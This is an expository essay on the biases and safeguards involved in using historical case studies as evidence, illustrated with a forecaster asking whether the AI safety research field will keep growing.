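# Using historical case studies as evidence about how a research field develops: biases and safeguards

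## What a historical case study is, and why its use as evidence is disputed

A historical case study is an account of one past episode of research that a writer uses to support a broader claim. Philosophers of science use case studies to defend general theories of how science works, and forecasters use them to predict how a young field will develop. Critics doubt that a handful of past episodes can support either conclusion.

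Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, will keep growing. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) found that the obvious ways of building up a young field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. AI safety has funders too, so she concludes that it will grow as the earlier fields did. She first generalizes from several episodes to young fields, then applies that general claim to AI safety. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the first step, but any weakness there also weakens the forecast.

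### How case studies became evidence

Burian's *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* describes case studies as studies of scientific work from a limited period, usually the work of particular scientists, laboratories, institutions or disciplines on a particular topic. The subject might be one laboratory's research strategy, the effect of a new technology on an old problem, or the effect of one foundation's money on the content of some research. The last of these is close to what the forecaster wants to know. *From Symbiosis to Specialization* (Nardi, 2026) summarises further criteria from the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch: a case study examines its episode in considerable detail and in context, takes in many variables, and tries to answer the question "what is this a case of?"

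That last question is hard to answer. If a foundation starts funding a field and the field then expands, the dates alone don't show whether this is a case of money building a discipline or of an already growing discipline attracting money.

Writers used the history of science long before they treated it as evidence. Adam Smith used his history of astronomy, published posthumously in 1795, to illustrate his ideas about what moves people to philosophical enquiry. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell tried to derive a timeless logic of discovery from the historical record. This changed with Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which opens by claiming that history could produce "a decisive transformation in the image of science". Until then, philosophers had worked largely with abstract models of theories and their confirmation. After Kuhn, many felt obliged to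 show that their models fitted what scientists had done, though Kuhn had not explained how to do so.

Ronald Giere objected in 1973 that facts about how scientists behaved cannot establish how they ought to behave. *Towards a Methodology for Integrated History and Philosophy of Science*, by Scholl and Räz, describes how he later changed his mind and came to regard philosophical claims about science as empirical theories. Empirical theories need data, and history supplies them. Giere's original objection hardly applies to forecasting anyway, because a prediction that a field will grow is about what will happen, not what ought to happen.

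The practice is now common, but estimates of how common depend on what one counts. In *The Case Study Method in Philosophy of Science*, Mizrahi searched an online archive of philosophy of science papers and found the phrase "case study" or "case studies" in 2,778 of 3,944 papers on general issues, or 70%. In the journal *Philosophy of Science*, the yearly share averaged 44% between 1934 and 2015 and rose over the period. The phrase is only a proxy, since a paper can mention case studies without resting its argument on one. Nardi searched abstracts in a much broader database, which also covers fields such as the history of ideas, and found the phrase in just under 2% of publications, a share that is also rising.

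### Pitt's dilemma

Most of the later debate responds to an objection Pitt raised in *The Dilemma of Case Studies* (2001). He asked what philosophers accomplish by appealing to a case study, and argued that they face a problem whichever way they proceed.

If a philosopher starts with a thesis and picks a case because it exemplifies that thesis, the agreement between the two is weak evidence for the thesis, because the philosopher looked for a case that agreed and may have left out history that didn't fit. If the philosopher starts with the case and has no thesis, the history may be sound, but it is unclear what follows from it, because "it is unreasonable to generalize from one case or even two or three".

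If a forecaster searched for fields that expanded after funders arrived, she would find some even if the money made no difference, because some fields expand anyway. If she instead read about a single field out of curiosity and noticed that a foundation paid for its first conferences, she would have no reason yet to think the next field resembles it.

More cases do not obviously help. Burian restates Pitt's dilemma before attacking it. On his account, Pitt argues that even a few hundred case studies would be too few to support a generalisation about something as diverse as science, unless the sample were free of systematic bias. Checking for that bias would require already knowing which episodes count as good science. More detail does not help either. Mizrahi imagines a meticulous study of Keith Richards, a musician who smokes and does not have cancer. However detailed the biography, it gives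 no support to the conclusion that musicians can smoke safely, because Richards may be an outlier.

In a companion paper, *The Problem with Case Studies*, Pitt tries to avoid this problem by suggesting that historians follow a "problematic" instead of an isolated experiment or laboratory. A problematic is a set of intellectual concerns that keeps a group of investigators at work over time. His example is the group formed by Copernicus, Tycho, Kepler, Galileo, Clavius and Scheiner, whose interests differed but who each had to take account of the others. But the historian still has to place the problematic in a context, and there are too many to choose from. For Galileo alone Pitt lists sixteen, among them the Medicean court, the Archimedean tradition, the Counter-Reformation and a personal struggle to support his family. A historian who picks the context that suits the argument has begged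 the question again. Pitt still thinks philosophers should pay attention to history, but he cannot find any "cash value" in case studies for a philosopher who starts from them.

### Four biases

"The history was chosen to fit" can mean several things. *Negotiating History* (Bolinska and Martin, 2019) distinguishes them, identifying four points at which a writer's commitments can distort an argument from cases.

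Construction bias arises when a historian turns the surviving record into a story. Steven Shapin, for example, studied phrenology in nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where people read character from the shape of the skull, and he stressed the social classes of those involved. Geoffrey Cantor replied that Shapin had not explained how social forces shaped anyone's beliefs. Katherina Kinzel, who emphasises the narrative character of historical accounts in *Narrative and Evidence*, holds that the two men were applying different standards of explanation.

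Selection bias occurs when the cases a writer cites are not representative of the cases the claim is about. A forecaster would commit it by listing six well-funded fields that flourished and omitting well-funded fields that stalled.

Interpretation bias occurs when scholars agree on what happened but draw conclusions about its causes based on their prior commitments. Around 1800, chemists and physicists attributed heat to a fluid called caloric. Caloric does not exist, but the theory had real successes. Stathis Psillos, who defends the view that successful theories are at least partly true, argues that these scientists were only modestly committed to caloric and that their successes did not depend on it. Hasok Chang and Kyle Stanford interpret the same history differently, holding that the scientists did believe in caloric and that their cautious phrasing followed the rhetorical conventions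 of the time.

Application bias enters when people who agree on a case and how to read it still draw different general conclusions from it. Historians agree on when physicists coined the word "electron" and what J. J. Thomson concluded from his cathode rays. The properties that physicists ascribed to electrons changed a great deal over the twentieth century. Whether this history supports believing in electrons as lasting entities depends on whether a name still refers to the same thing when the description attached to it changes, which is a question in the philosophy of language.

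It helps to distinguish these biases because a remedy for one may not correct the others. Reading a second historian's account of the same field may expose a slanted story, but it doesn't add the fields missing from the list. A forecaster with a complete list still can't tell from it whether the money came before the growth or followed it.

### Objections about history itself

Bolinska and Martin set apart two further objections, which they call metaphysical. These would stand even if every historian and philosopher worked without bias.

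According to the first, the concepts of science keep changing, so there is nothing stable to generalise about. Pitt calls this a Heraclitian view, after Heraclitus, who taught that everything changes. His main example is observation. When Galileo turned a telescope on the moons of Jupiter, the word "scientific" was not yet in use, and it is unclear whether anyone then had a formal notion of an observation as distinct from a sighting. Four centuries later, the Galileo space probe measured the surface of Jupiter's moon Io and sent the encoded measurements to Earth, where computers turned them into pictures. People accept those pictures as observations too. If the word covers such different activities, a lesson about one may not hold for the other. The forecaster should likewise worry that "field" and "funder" have meant different things at different times.

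*Thinking through Historical Cases* (Virmajoki, 2020) points out a problem with a natural response, which is to relax the standard and accept past episodes that were scientific enough. So many episodes then qualify that some will support almost any theory, while a defender can dismiss every awkward episode as not relevantly similar. The theory can then never be shown to be wrong. A forecaster protects her claim in the same way if she dismisses every example of a field that stalled as not really like AI safety.

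Burian thinks Pitt exaggerates how quickly science changes. Some knowledge does vanish quickly. For example, nobody can now read the electronic data from the Mercury rockets, because no computer with the right operating system survives. But a discipline's larger problems last much longer, and at any given time its members roughly agree on which claims are secure and what would overturn them. That agreement lets a historian draw reasonable boundaries around a case. This seems a fair answer for established sciences, which are Burian's examples, but less convincing for a field in its first decades, when such agreement may not have formed.

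The second metaphysical objection is that history could have gone otherwise. An outcome may have been a matter of chance, or it may have depended on something beside the point. In 1919 Arthur Eddington measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and reported agreement with Einstein's theory. Philosophers came to treat the episode as a model of evidence deciding between theories. Then in 1980 John Earman and Clark Glymour concluded that Eddington and his collaborator Frank Dyson had thrown out a good part of their data, and others suggested that Eddington, a pacifist, wanted to mend relations with German science after the war. If politics produced the result, the episode has no bearing on how evidence decides between theories. (Daniel Kennefick has since argued that the two men knew their instruments well and had good reason to discard what they did.)

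Bolinska and Martin do not accept that chance determines every historical outcome. Physical systems range from computer circuits, which behave identically across a wide span of temperatures, to the weather, which small disturbances can transform. They see no reason to think historical processes are all equally sensitive, so the historian has to argue, case by case, what a given outcome was sensitive to. On their account, an episode can serve as evidence if its outcome depended on the factors the question is about, and they call such an episode a canonical case.

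Virmajoki agrees with the test but doubts that it answers Pitt. If Pitt's claim is simply that science differs from one era to the next, a case may pass the test and still fail to generalise. Showing what an outcome depended on also usually requires comparing the case with similar ones, which are scarce if science varies as much as Pitt believes.

### What the defenders claim

Burian calls the dilemma false. He thinks it troubles only those who expect case studies to reveal the method of science, which he does not believe exists. He would group cases, either by following one problem over a long period or by comparing approaches to it across laboratories and disciplines.

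Burian's own example is Jean Brachet, a Belgian biologist who began tracing where the nucleic acids DNA and RNA occur in cells and embryos in 1927. The orthodox view was that RNA belonged to plants and DNA to animals. Brachet worked by improving his techniques, with no theory about the distribution of DNA and RNA to test. One technique used an enzyme that attacks RNA but not DNA, which let him stain the two separately. By 1952 he had strong support for the claims that DNA occurs only in the nucleus, that RNA leaves the nucleus for the rest of the cell, and that cells need plentiful RNA to make much protein. Burian calls this exploratory experimentation. It had no place in standard philosophical accounts, in which the role of experiments was to test hypotheses, support them by induction or help to choose the best explanation.

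Burian's example works because he uses it only to show that a kind of research exists and that philosophers have overlooked it. One well-documented case is enough for that, even if he chose it for the purpose. *Doing History & Philosophy of Science like Paleontology* (2017), a blog post from Extinct, argues on related grounds that case studies can justify a claim in ways other than counting instances, since philosophers also use them to develop their conceptual tools. The forecaster, however, does need something like a count, because she wants to know how likely a funded field is to grow, and one good case would show her only that it can. Burian expects case studies to yield only regional and fallible standards, and he grants that generalising from them risks hasty generalisation and sample bias.

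In *Why the dilemma of case studies misses the point*, Scholl, Nickelsen and Räz take both of Pitt's worries seriously but deny that they refute the practice. They think the worries show that it lacks an explicit method. They ask for stated selection criteria to guard against bias, including a preference for cases that challenge the thesis. To avoid hasty generalisation, they propose treating a match or mismatch between case and thesis as the start of an inquiry into where the thesis applies, rather than as confirmation or refutation.

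Scholl and Räz illustrate this with an example of their own. The philosopher Michael Weisberg distinguished scientists who build models from scientists who represent the world directly, and placed Charles Darwin's work on coral atolls in the direct group. Scholl and Räz objected that atolls form over centuries, so Darwin could not watch the process and had to model it in his head. They moved Darwin to the modeling group, but did not conclude from this one mismatch that direct representation never occurs. They began to suspect that the direct category was superfluous only when Weisberg's second example, Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, did not fit it either.

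This is good advice for forecasters because it leads them to ask which funded fields grow, rather than whether funded fields grow. But a thesis that narrows with every failure is hard to distinguish from the protected theory that Virmajoki describes, unless its author sets its scope before looking at the next case.

### Whether the biases are special

Bolinska and Martin give the most general reply. They argue that the four biases threaten every practice that aims at knowledge, so the biases are no more reason to give up case studies than to give up science or philosophy. Scientists can cherry-pick data, for example, and philosophers can rig thought experiments. Writers can choose cases to suit a thesis, but they don't have to, and colleagues can point out that a sample is unrepresentative or supply a counterexample. Even application bias can be remedied by settling the disputed principle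 on independent grounds before looking at what the history implies. In the electron example, that means choosing a theory of how names refer before asking which view of electrons the history favours.

This reply succeeds against someone who would ban case studies, but it gives little help to a forecaster deciding how far to trust the ones in front of her. It establishes that the problem is ordinary, but not that it is small. Mizrahi accepts that the biases are not special to case studies but draws the opposite conclusion, since an inference from one instance to most instances is weak in every subject. The comparison with the sciences is not entirely reassuring either. Experimenters can use randomisation to guard against biased selection, but, as Scholl and Räz acknowledge, no suitable database exists from which to draw historical cases at random.

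Even when everyone is careful, a case study can support different conclusions. Virmajoki cites a study of how Darwin's theory won acceptance, which one can read as showing the importance of social values in science or the importance of new empirical findings. Both readings are almost explicit in the original study.

Selection can mislead a forecaster even when every case study is accurate. Suppose that half of all well-funded young fields grow, and that historians write about 90% of those that grow and 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 such fields, they would write about 45 successes and 5 failures. A forecaster who read all 50 histories, each accurate and fair, would estimate the success rate at 90% when it is really 50%. To correct her estimate, she would need to know how historians chose which fields to write about, because reading the histories more carefully would not lower it.

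Bolinska and Martin do not estimate how large any of the four biases tends to be. They also do not develop the standards of care, because they think working them out requires a long-term commitment from the discipline.

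## Stating the claim before looking at the cases

Before reading any histories, a forecaster can prevent some of these errors by writing down what she is claiming, which fields the claim covers and what would count against it. "Funded fields grow" is too vague. It could mean that funded fields can grow, that most of them do, that funding makes them grow, or that funders should pay for new fields, and each version needs different evidence.

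Bolinska and Martin cite the philosopher Jutta Schickore's complaint that philosophers are often vague about what they are generalising over. If a claim's scope is vague, nobody can tell which cases bear on it or how far it applies. A forecaster also needs to decide early what would refute her claim, because later she will be tempted to explain away every field that stalled. Researchers sometimes specify this in advance. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) set out three expectations about AI conference papers and the results that would contradict each.

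### Four kinds of claim

The least demanding claim is that something can happen. As with Burian's example of exploratory experimentation, one accurate case establishes it, even a hand-picked one. One study Mizrahi quotes, on industrial research into giant magnetoresistance (a physical effect), concludes that epistemic merits "can also prosper in less sensational cases of industrial research". Mizrahi lists it among case studies that serve a general thesis, but the thesis is only that industrial research can be sound, so one example is enough. A claim that most industrial research is sound would have required a survey.

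A single case can also refute a claim that allows no exceptions. One well-funded field that stalled disproves "funding always produces growth" but not "funding usually produces growth". McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, points out that exceptionless claims are rare in the social sciences.

A claim about how often something happens needs many cases, and the forecaster has to choose them by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. If she draws 10 funded fields at random from a complete list and 5 grew, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 24% to 76%. If she draws 100 and 50 grew, the interval narrows to about 40% to 60%. Neither interval means much without the random draw, since 100 fields that historians wrote about because they flourished will mislead her as badly as 10.

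McAllister separates two kinds of claims about causes. A historian may ask why a particular field grew, working back from the outcome, or what funding usually does to a field, working forward from the cause. One case studied in depth suits the first question because the historian can retrace the steps that led to the outcome. The second calls for a comparison across many fields, including some that never received funding.

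McAllister illustrates the difference with John Snow's work on cholera in London in the 1850s. Snow first studied a small number of people closely. He noticed that the disease seemed to attack the digestive tract first, and that few residents of buildings with a private water supply fell ill, so he suspected contaminated water. He then collected only a couple of facts about each of many Londoners and compared how often cholera struck households with different water sources. The comparison confirmed his suspicion and led him to the Broad Street pump. A forecaster could likewise study one field closely, come to suspect that fellowships kept its early researchers from leaving, and then compare fields with and without fellowships.

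Claims about what researchers ought to do raise a problem of circularity. A philosopher who wants to learn from history how scientists should reason needs examples of good reasoning, but finding them requires some standard of good reasoning. Hudson (2006), in *The Relevance of History to Philosophy of Science*, proposes provisionally sorting cases into good and bad reasoning, then revising the sorting. Newton's argument for universal gravitation starts among the good cases, for example, and Trofim Lysenko's attack on Mendelian genetics among the bad. If a method turns up in the work of only one admired scientist, or also in the work of discredited ones, the philosopher should hesitate to draw a lesson from it. Philosophers may also consult their own sense of good reasoning, but scientists' practice can override it. For instance, many philosophers recommend confirming data by physically different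 methods, but Hudson does not see most scientists doing so and counts that against the recommendation.

On this approach the philosopher needs cases of both good and bad work, though Hudson does not think she needs many. He compares her to the doctors who first encountered the respiratory disease SARS and recognised a new illness in a confusing set of patients before they had much data. He argues that collecting more data is fruitless for someone who has no idea what to look for. This is a fair defence of forming a hypothesis from a few cases, and Hudson expects the researcher to test it afterwards. But the forecaster's question about funded fields is like asking what share of SARS patients would die, which the doctors could not work out just by recognising that the disease was new.

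If she also claims that funders should pay for fellowships, she needs evidence about what fellowships do and a judgement about which outcomes are worth having. A funder who wants more researchers and one who wants better research may disagree about whether the same growth was a success.

### Questions that call for counting

McAllister's main complaint is that philosophers have used case studies for questions that required counting. His clearest example is a project at Virginia Polytechnic Institute in the 1980s. Larry Laudan and his team gathered some 250 hypotheses about how science changes from the writings of Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend, Imre Lakatos and Laudan himself. The project's leaders then commissioned what they called case studies to test 32 of them. Nearly all 32 stated a relation between quantities.

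One of these was a version of Planck's principle, the idea that younger scientists accept new theories sooner than older ones. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond had a better way to test it. They recorded the ages of 67 British scientists in 1859, when Darwin published *The Origin of Species*, and at the first sign that each had accepted evolution, if he ever did. Those who had accepted it by 1869 were 39.6 years old on average in 1859, and those who had not were 48.1. This difference seems to fit the principle, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, and among those who changed their minds, the older scientists did so as quickly as the younger ones. Hull and his colleagues concluded that, on balance, the evidence went against the principle. A writer who picked only older scientists who resisted evolution could have found several in the same group and reported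 the opposite.

The Virginia project did include one sound test of the principle. C. E. Perrin compared the ages of 69 chemists with the dates they adopted the oxygen theory of combustion, and his results also contradicted the principle. The volume's editors labelled this a case study, although Perrin used the same counting method as Hull and his colleagues.

McAllister therefore sees no dilemma in Pitt's objection. In his view, a case study is for producing a hypothesis, which someone then tests by counting, so he can give up generalising from case studies, the use Pitt attacked. On this view, the forecaster can use the histories she has read to decide what to look for in other fields, but not to estimate how often she will find it.

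Some questions may be impossible to answer by counting. McAllister would test scientific realism, the view that theories succeed because they identify real things, by rating many past theories on how well they predicted and how well they picked out what exists, then checking whether the two ratings are correlated. He admits that such ratings are harder to obtain than scientists' ages. Virmajoki replies in *Thinking through Historical Cases* that much of the philosophical work is deciding what a "degree of referential success" would even be, so a method that takes the ratings for granted skips that work. Discussing Wawro and Katznelson's *Time Counts*, a work on quantitative methods for history, Carpenter (2023) argues more broadly that cases often matter precisely because nobody can count them, and that rigour may require leaving part of the work unquantified.

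Both replies are reasonable, but neither helps someone who wants to say "most". If the forecaster's question can't easily be answered by counting, neither can any question whose answer contains a proportion. Growth looks easier to measure than truth because she can count papers or people, but she first has to decide which ones to include, and that choice can determine the result.

### Application bias

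In the electron example, scholars agree on the history but disagree about whether it supports a view called entity realism. If scientists know enough about an unobservable thing to use it to manipulate other things, entity realists believe that it exists, and they keep this belief even when theories about the thing change. Whether the electron's history supports them depends on which theory of reference is used, that is, which account of what makes a name refer to a particular thing.

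According to the causal theory of reference, later speakers refer to the thing that was first given a name because their use of the name goes back to that first naming. On this theory, physicists in 1900 and 1990 referred to the same thing by "electron" and were correcting their beliefs about it, which supports entity realism. According to descriptivist theories, what a name refers to depends partly on the description attached to it. If the description changed enough, the later physicists were using the old name for something else, and the case no longer supports entity realism. More detail about cathode rays would not decide between these readings.

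The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty infers that case studies cannot settle the dispute. Bolinska and Martin propose choosing the theory of reference first, on independent grounds. They consider the objection that people are surer of the historical facts than of any such theory. They reply that the argument needs some theory of reference, so the philosopher must at least not pick one for the result it gives. The conclusion then holds relative to the chosen theory.

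Virmajoki argues in *Thinking through Historical Cases* that, in general, a historical finding H supports a claim P only if one accepts a framework F. Suppose scientists dropped a theory after an experiment contradicted it, but only once they had a better one. Someone who believes science advances by refutation will count this as a confirming case, while an opponent will say the scientists compared two theories and kept the better one. Virmajoki sees no reason why people could not assess F separately from P.

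That is often possible, but separate assessment may not produce agreement. Bolinska and Martin note that some philosophical debates last for centuries. When the framework remains in dispute, the forecaster can work out and report the result under each version, which at least shows readers how much the result depends on the choice.

### What belongs to AI safety

In a forecast about AI safety, the definition of the field plays the part that the theory of reference plays for the electron. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three definitions:

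- **The Safety Conception** takes in any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased algorithms, misinformation and breaches of privacy belongs to the field along with work on human extinction.
- **The Catastrophic Conception** limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. It pushes research on bias and privacy to the margins or leaves it out.
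- **The Engineering Conception** admits work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood. It excludes philosophical arguments about why advanced AI might seek power, as well as proposals to license large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but often talk and act as if one of the narrower conceptions were true. A forecaster who asks researchers to define AI safety may therefore draw the field's boundary differently from one who looks at which work they treat as AI safety.

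The choice changes the size of the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. A forecaster who counts only the first group gets a field less than half as large as one who counts all three. The larger total is somewhat too large for the Safety Conception, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude ethical work that does not aim to reduce harm, such as work on when the exercise of power is legitimate.

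Whether the field grew at all can also depend on the definition. If papers on catastrophic harm rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year while papers on other harms fall from 3,000 to 1,000, the field has tripled under the Catastrophic Conception but has not grown under the Safety Conception, because the total is still 4,000.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception because it explains what the field's varied research has in common, and because they expect it to reduce harm by bringing neglected work more attention and influence on policy. Neither reason depends on how fast the field has grown, so a forecaster who adopts their definition for these reasons avoids application bias. But they are asking what the field ought to include, and she may have a different purpose. If she advises a funder who supports only work on catastrophic risk, the narrower definition fits the funder's question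 better. Whichever definition she chooses, she has to define her comparison fields equally broadly. Otherwise she could make AI safety look exceptional just by defining it more broadly than the others.

### Uses that need no close resemblance

Some writers use history for purposes other than forecasting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from the history of nuclear technology. Critics point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is general-purpose software that private companies develop and inspectors can hardly detect. Hatz replies that the comparison has at least three uses even if the two technologies aren't closely alike.

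Nuclear history can supply concepts. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which a state would hold back from seeking dominance through superintelligent AI because its rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. Nuclear history can also widen the range of options people take seriously. After the Second World War, American officials proposed giving an international body a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but later writers can cite it as a precedent for international control of AI.

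The third use is to give warnings, and Hatz's review includes a dispute about secrecy. After fission was discovered in 1938, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret. Katja Grace studied the episode in 2015 and found that he had limited or ambiguous success, though his efforts probably helped bring about later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. The philosopher Toby Ord was more sceptical in 2022, after looking at the Manhattan Project, whose security Soviet spies defeated. He warned against postponing AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. He argued that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak at a similar rate and rival teams would stay close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation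 requires.

Grace and Ord disagree less than it seems, since Grace studied voluntary silence among scientists and Ord studied a military programme. Both show that secrecy can fall short, and a planner who had assumed that secrets would hold should take that possibility seriously. Ord's statement about the rate of leaks needs more evidence than a claim about what can happen. To say how likely an AI project is to lose its secrets, he would need to know how often comparable projects kept theirs, and the Manhattan Project is only one project. Writers chose it for the scale of the danger, and a project that attracts the best spies may leak more than most.

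Hatz records similar cautions from the reviewed works. Ord notes that history doesn't directly show what would otherwise have happened, and Zaidi and Dafoe mention that they have a single case and that the record may be biased. Hatz rightly says that the differences between nuclear technology and AI can make a warning more instructive, because they show why a nuclear solution would fail for AI. But those differences also make the nuclear outcome a poorer guide to how likely a similar outcome is for AI.

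### A filled-in template

Suppose the forecaster wants to know how often funded fields grow. She should measure growth by a field's share of all research in its parent discipline, because raw counts rise almost everywhere. Derek de Solla Price, whose work McAllister cites, found that science had grown exponentially since 1660, doubling every ten to fifteen years. AI research has recently grown much faster. The ten conferences that Silva examined accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share would have nearly tripled its output.

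Her completed template might look like this. She chose the thresholds herself, and another forecaster could defend different ones if that forecaster also set them before looking at the cases.

| Entry | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Most young research fields with dedicated funding double their share of their parent discipline's papers within ten years. |
| Kind of claim | How often something happens. She makes no claim yet about whether the money caused the growth or whether funders ought to provide it. |
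| Fields covered | Fields that had outside funding for workshops, fellowships or posts within ten years of their first technical agenda. |
| Fields left out | Fields whose first agenda is less than twenty years old, because their outcome is still unknown. She may not drop a field later for being unlike AI safety. |
| Boundary of the field | For AI safety, work on catastrophic harms, with a second count that includes all harms. Each comparison field also gets a narrow and a broad count. |
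| Measure | Share of papers at the parent discipline's main conferences or journals, which she lists before counting. |
| Period | From the tenth to the twentieth year after the first agenda. For AI safety, which got its early technical agenda in 2016, this means 2026 to 2036. |
| Source of cases | A random draw of 100 fields from a list that someone compiled without regard to which ones grew. If she cannot find or build such a list, she claims only that funded fields can grow. |
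| What counts against the claim | Half or fewer of the fields in the draw double their share. |
| What counts against applying it to AI safety | A difference between AI safety and the covered fields that she can show affected growth among those fields. |
| Forecast for AI safety | The share in 2036 is at least twice the share in 2026. If the 2026 figure is close to the 6.4% that Silva found for 2025, the field has to reach about 13%. |

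## Choosing which cases to study

The forecaster now knows which fields her claim covers and has to choose which of them to read about. This choice can introduce selection bias. If the fields she reads about grew more often than the rest, she will overestimate how often funded fields grow, even if each history is accurate.

Pitt's dilemma highlights one way a set of cases can become unrepresentative, when a writer keeps the cases that fit her thesis and drops the others. A forecaster who avoids this can still end up with an unrepresentative set. She may study only successes because she wants to explain success, or rely on books and archives that exist mainly for fields that lasted. She may also borrow examples that earlier writers chose for different purposes.

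### Choosing by outcome

Researchers who want to explain an outcome usually start with places where it happened. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains the problem with this approach in comparative politics. Suppose countries A and B grew fast while C to G grew slowly. A researcher studies only A and B, finds a factor they share, and concludes that it produced their growth. This assumes that C to G have less of that factor, which the researcher never checked.

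Her main example concerns labour. Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all industrialised quickly. In each country the government tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, so the scholars concluded that suppressing labour helps an economy grow. They had plausible reasons, for example that a quiet workforce attracts foreign investors.

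Geddes tested the idea by comparing labour repression with growth in income per person across developing countries between 1960 and 1982. She left out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. She scored repression in the rest from 1, where unions organised and went on strike freely, to 4, where the government banned or wholly controlled unions, strikes never happened, or workers faced severe violence. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the whole set it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

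The East Asian result shows how choosing countries by region can unintentionally select for growth. East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year in this period, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing that region had much the same effect as choosing fast growers. A forecaster who read only about fields based at rich universities would make the same mistake if fields grow faster at those universities.

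The labour theory may apply only to countries that have already begun to industrialise, so Geddes repeated the test on countries at least as advanced as South Korea. Repression accounted for 1% of the variation in growth. Growth looked highest at moderate levels of repression, but this pattern weakened markedly when she added a few more countries. She doesn't claim to have refuted the theory, since other differences between the countries could be hiding a real effect. In all, Geddes retested three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and her conclusions differed from the originals each time. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that discussions of the problem sometimes stall over which cases make the right comparison. The forecaster can avoid some of these disagreements by deciding in advance which fields to cover.

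Choosing cases by their outcome is sometimes right. *Paired Comparison and Theory Development Considerations for Case Selection* recommends it for many tests of necessary conditions. If the forecaster claims that no field grows without a large funder, she should look at fields that grew, because only a field that grew without one can disprove her claim.

### Surviving records and stock examples

Even a forecaster who looks for stalled fields may find little written about them. A field that ended after two workshops may leave only a few letters in a foundation's files, while successful fields acquire journals, institutes and retired founders who write about the early days. When Muehlhauser studied bioethics, for example, he could list ten works on its history, including an account of the Hastings Center, an early institute, written by its first president.

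Lost records add to the bias caused by historians' preference for successes. In the earlier example, where half of all funded fields grew, that preference alone raised the forecaster's estimate of the success rate to 90%. If half the failures had also left no records, her estimate would have risen to about 95%.

Bolinska and Martin (2021), in *The tragedy of the canon*, argue that philosophers choose cases to suit their own questions, and that later philosophers reuse these cases because they are familiar. Nobody decides what the whole collection should contain. It is path dependent, meaning that the cases philosophers study today depend on which ones their predecessors happened to take up first. The title alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which people who each use a shared resource sensibly end up ruining it.

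The cases philosophers develop earliest in a debate have an outsized influence on it, which Bolinska and Martin call a founder effect. Philosophers also prefer successful science and tend to look for it in the work of celebrated scientists. Sometimes they choose cases just by taste. Imre Lakatos, for example, held that good research programmes predict new facts, and he supported this with examples from programmes he admired.

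This has left philosophers with an unrepresentative picture of science. Through the 1990s they concentrated on physics, especially cosmology and high-energy physics, although most physicists of the past half century have worked on other subjects, such as solids, plasmas and materials. High-energy physics has much larger experiments than these areas and an unusually sharp division between theorists and experimenters. When Ian Hacking started a debate in 1999 about whether successful science could have reached different results, contributors turned to quantum mechanics and quarks because historians had already studied those cases in detail. Others have since developed a promising case from early genetics, but they had to build it from scratch, and it has had less influence.

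A story from optics shows how long a stock example can go unchecked. It bears on a disagreement among philosophers over whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting something new than for explaining something already known. In 1817 the French Academy of Sciences announced a prize for work on diffraction, the way light spreads around edges. Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a paper that treated light as a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, a disk lit from a single point should cast a shadow with a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and found the spot. According to the usual story, this won the argument for the wave theory.

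Edmund Whittaker, Thomas Kuhn and Ronald Giere all used the story of Fresnel's prize and the bright spot to support the special value of new predictions. Bolinska and Martin recount that when John Worrall went back to the sources in 1989, he found that Fresnel had only one competitor, whose entry was mediocre. The prize citation praised Fresnel's experimental techniques and methods of calculation, and avoided mentioning any theory of light. The judges who believed that light was made of particles continued to believe it, at least for some time. The committee was most impressed by how simply Fresnel explained diffraction at a straight edge, which physicists already knew about. The bright spot seems to have played a minor part at best.

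The prediction did come true, however, so the case is still good evidence for other claims. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, uses the spot to show that a theory can succeed even though it relies on something that does not exist, in this case an ether that carries light. Worrall's findings don't affect that argument. They only rule out using the spot as evidence that scientists gave extra weight to new predictions.

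Bolinska and Martin think the story lasted because philosophers first used it to illustrate a logical point, for which a tidy version was good enough. Later philosophers began to treat historical cases as evidence but kept many of the old examples. After Worrall, Stephen Brush examined cases from physics, astronomy, chemistry and biology and found that successful new predictions did little to persuade scientists. Brush considers even this survey too narrow, because most available examples come from scientific revolutions rather than ordinary research.

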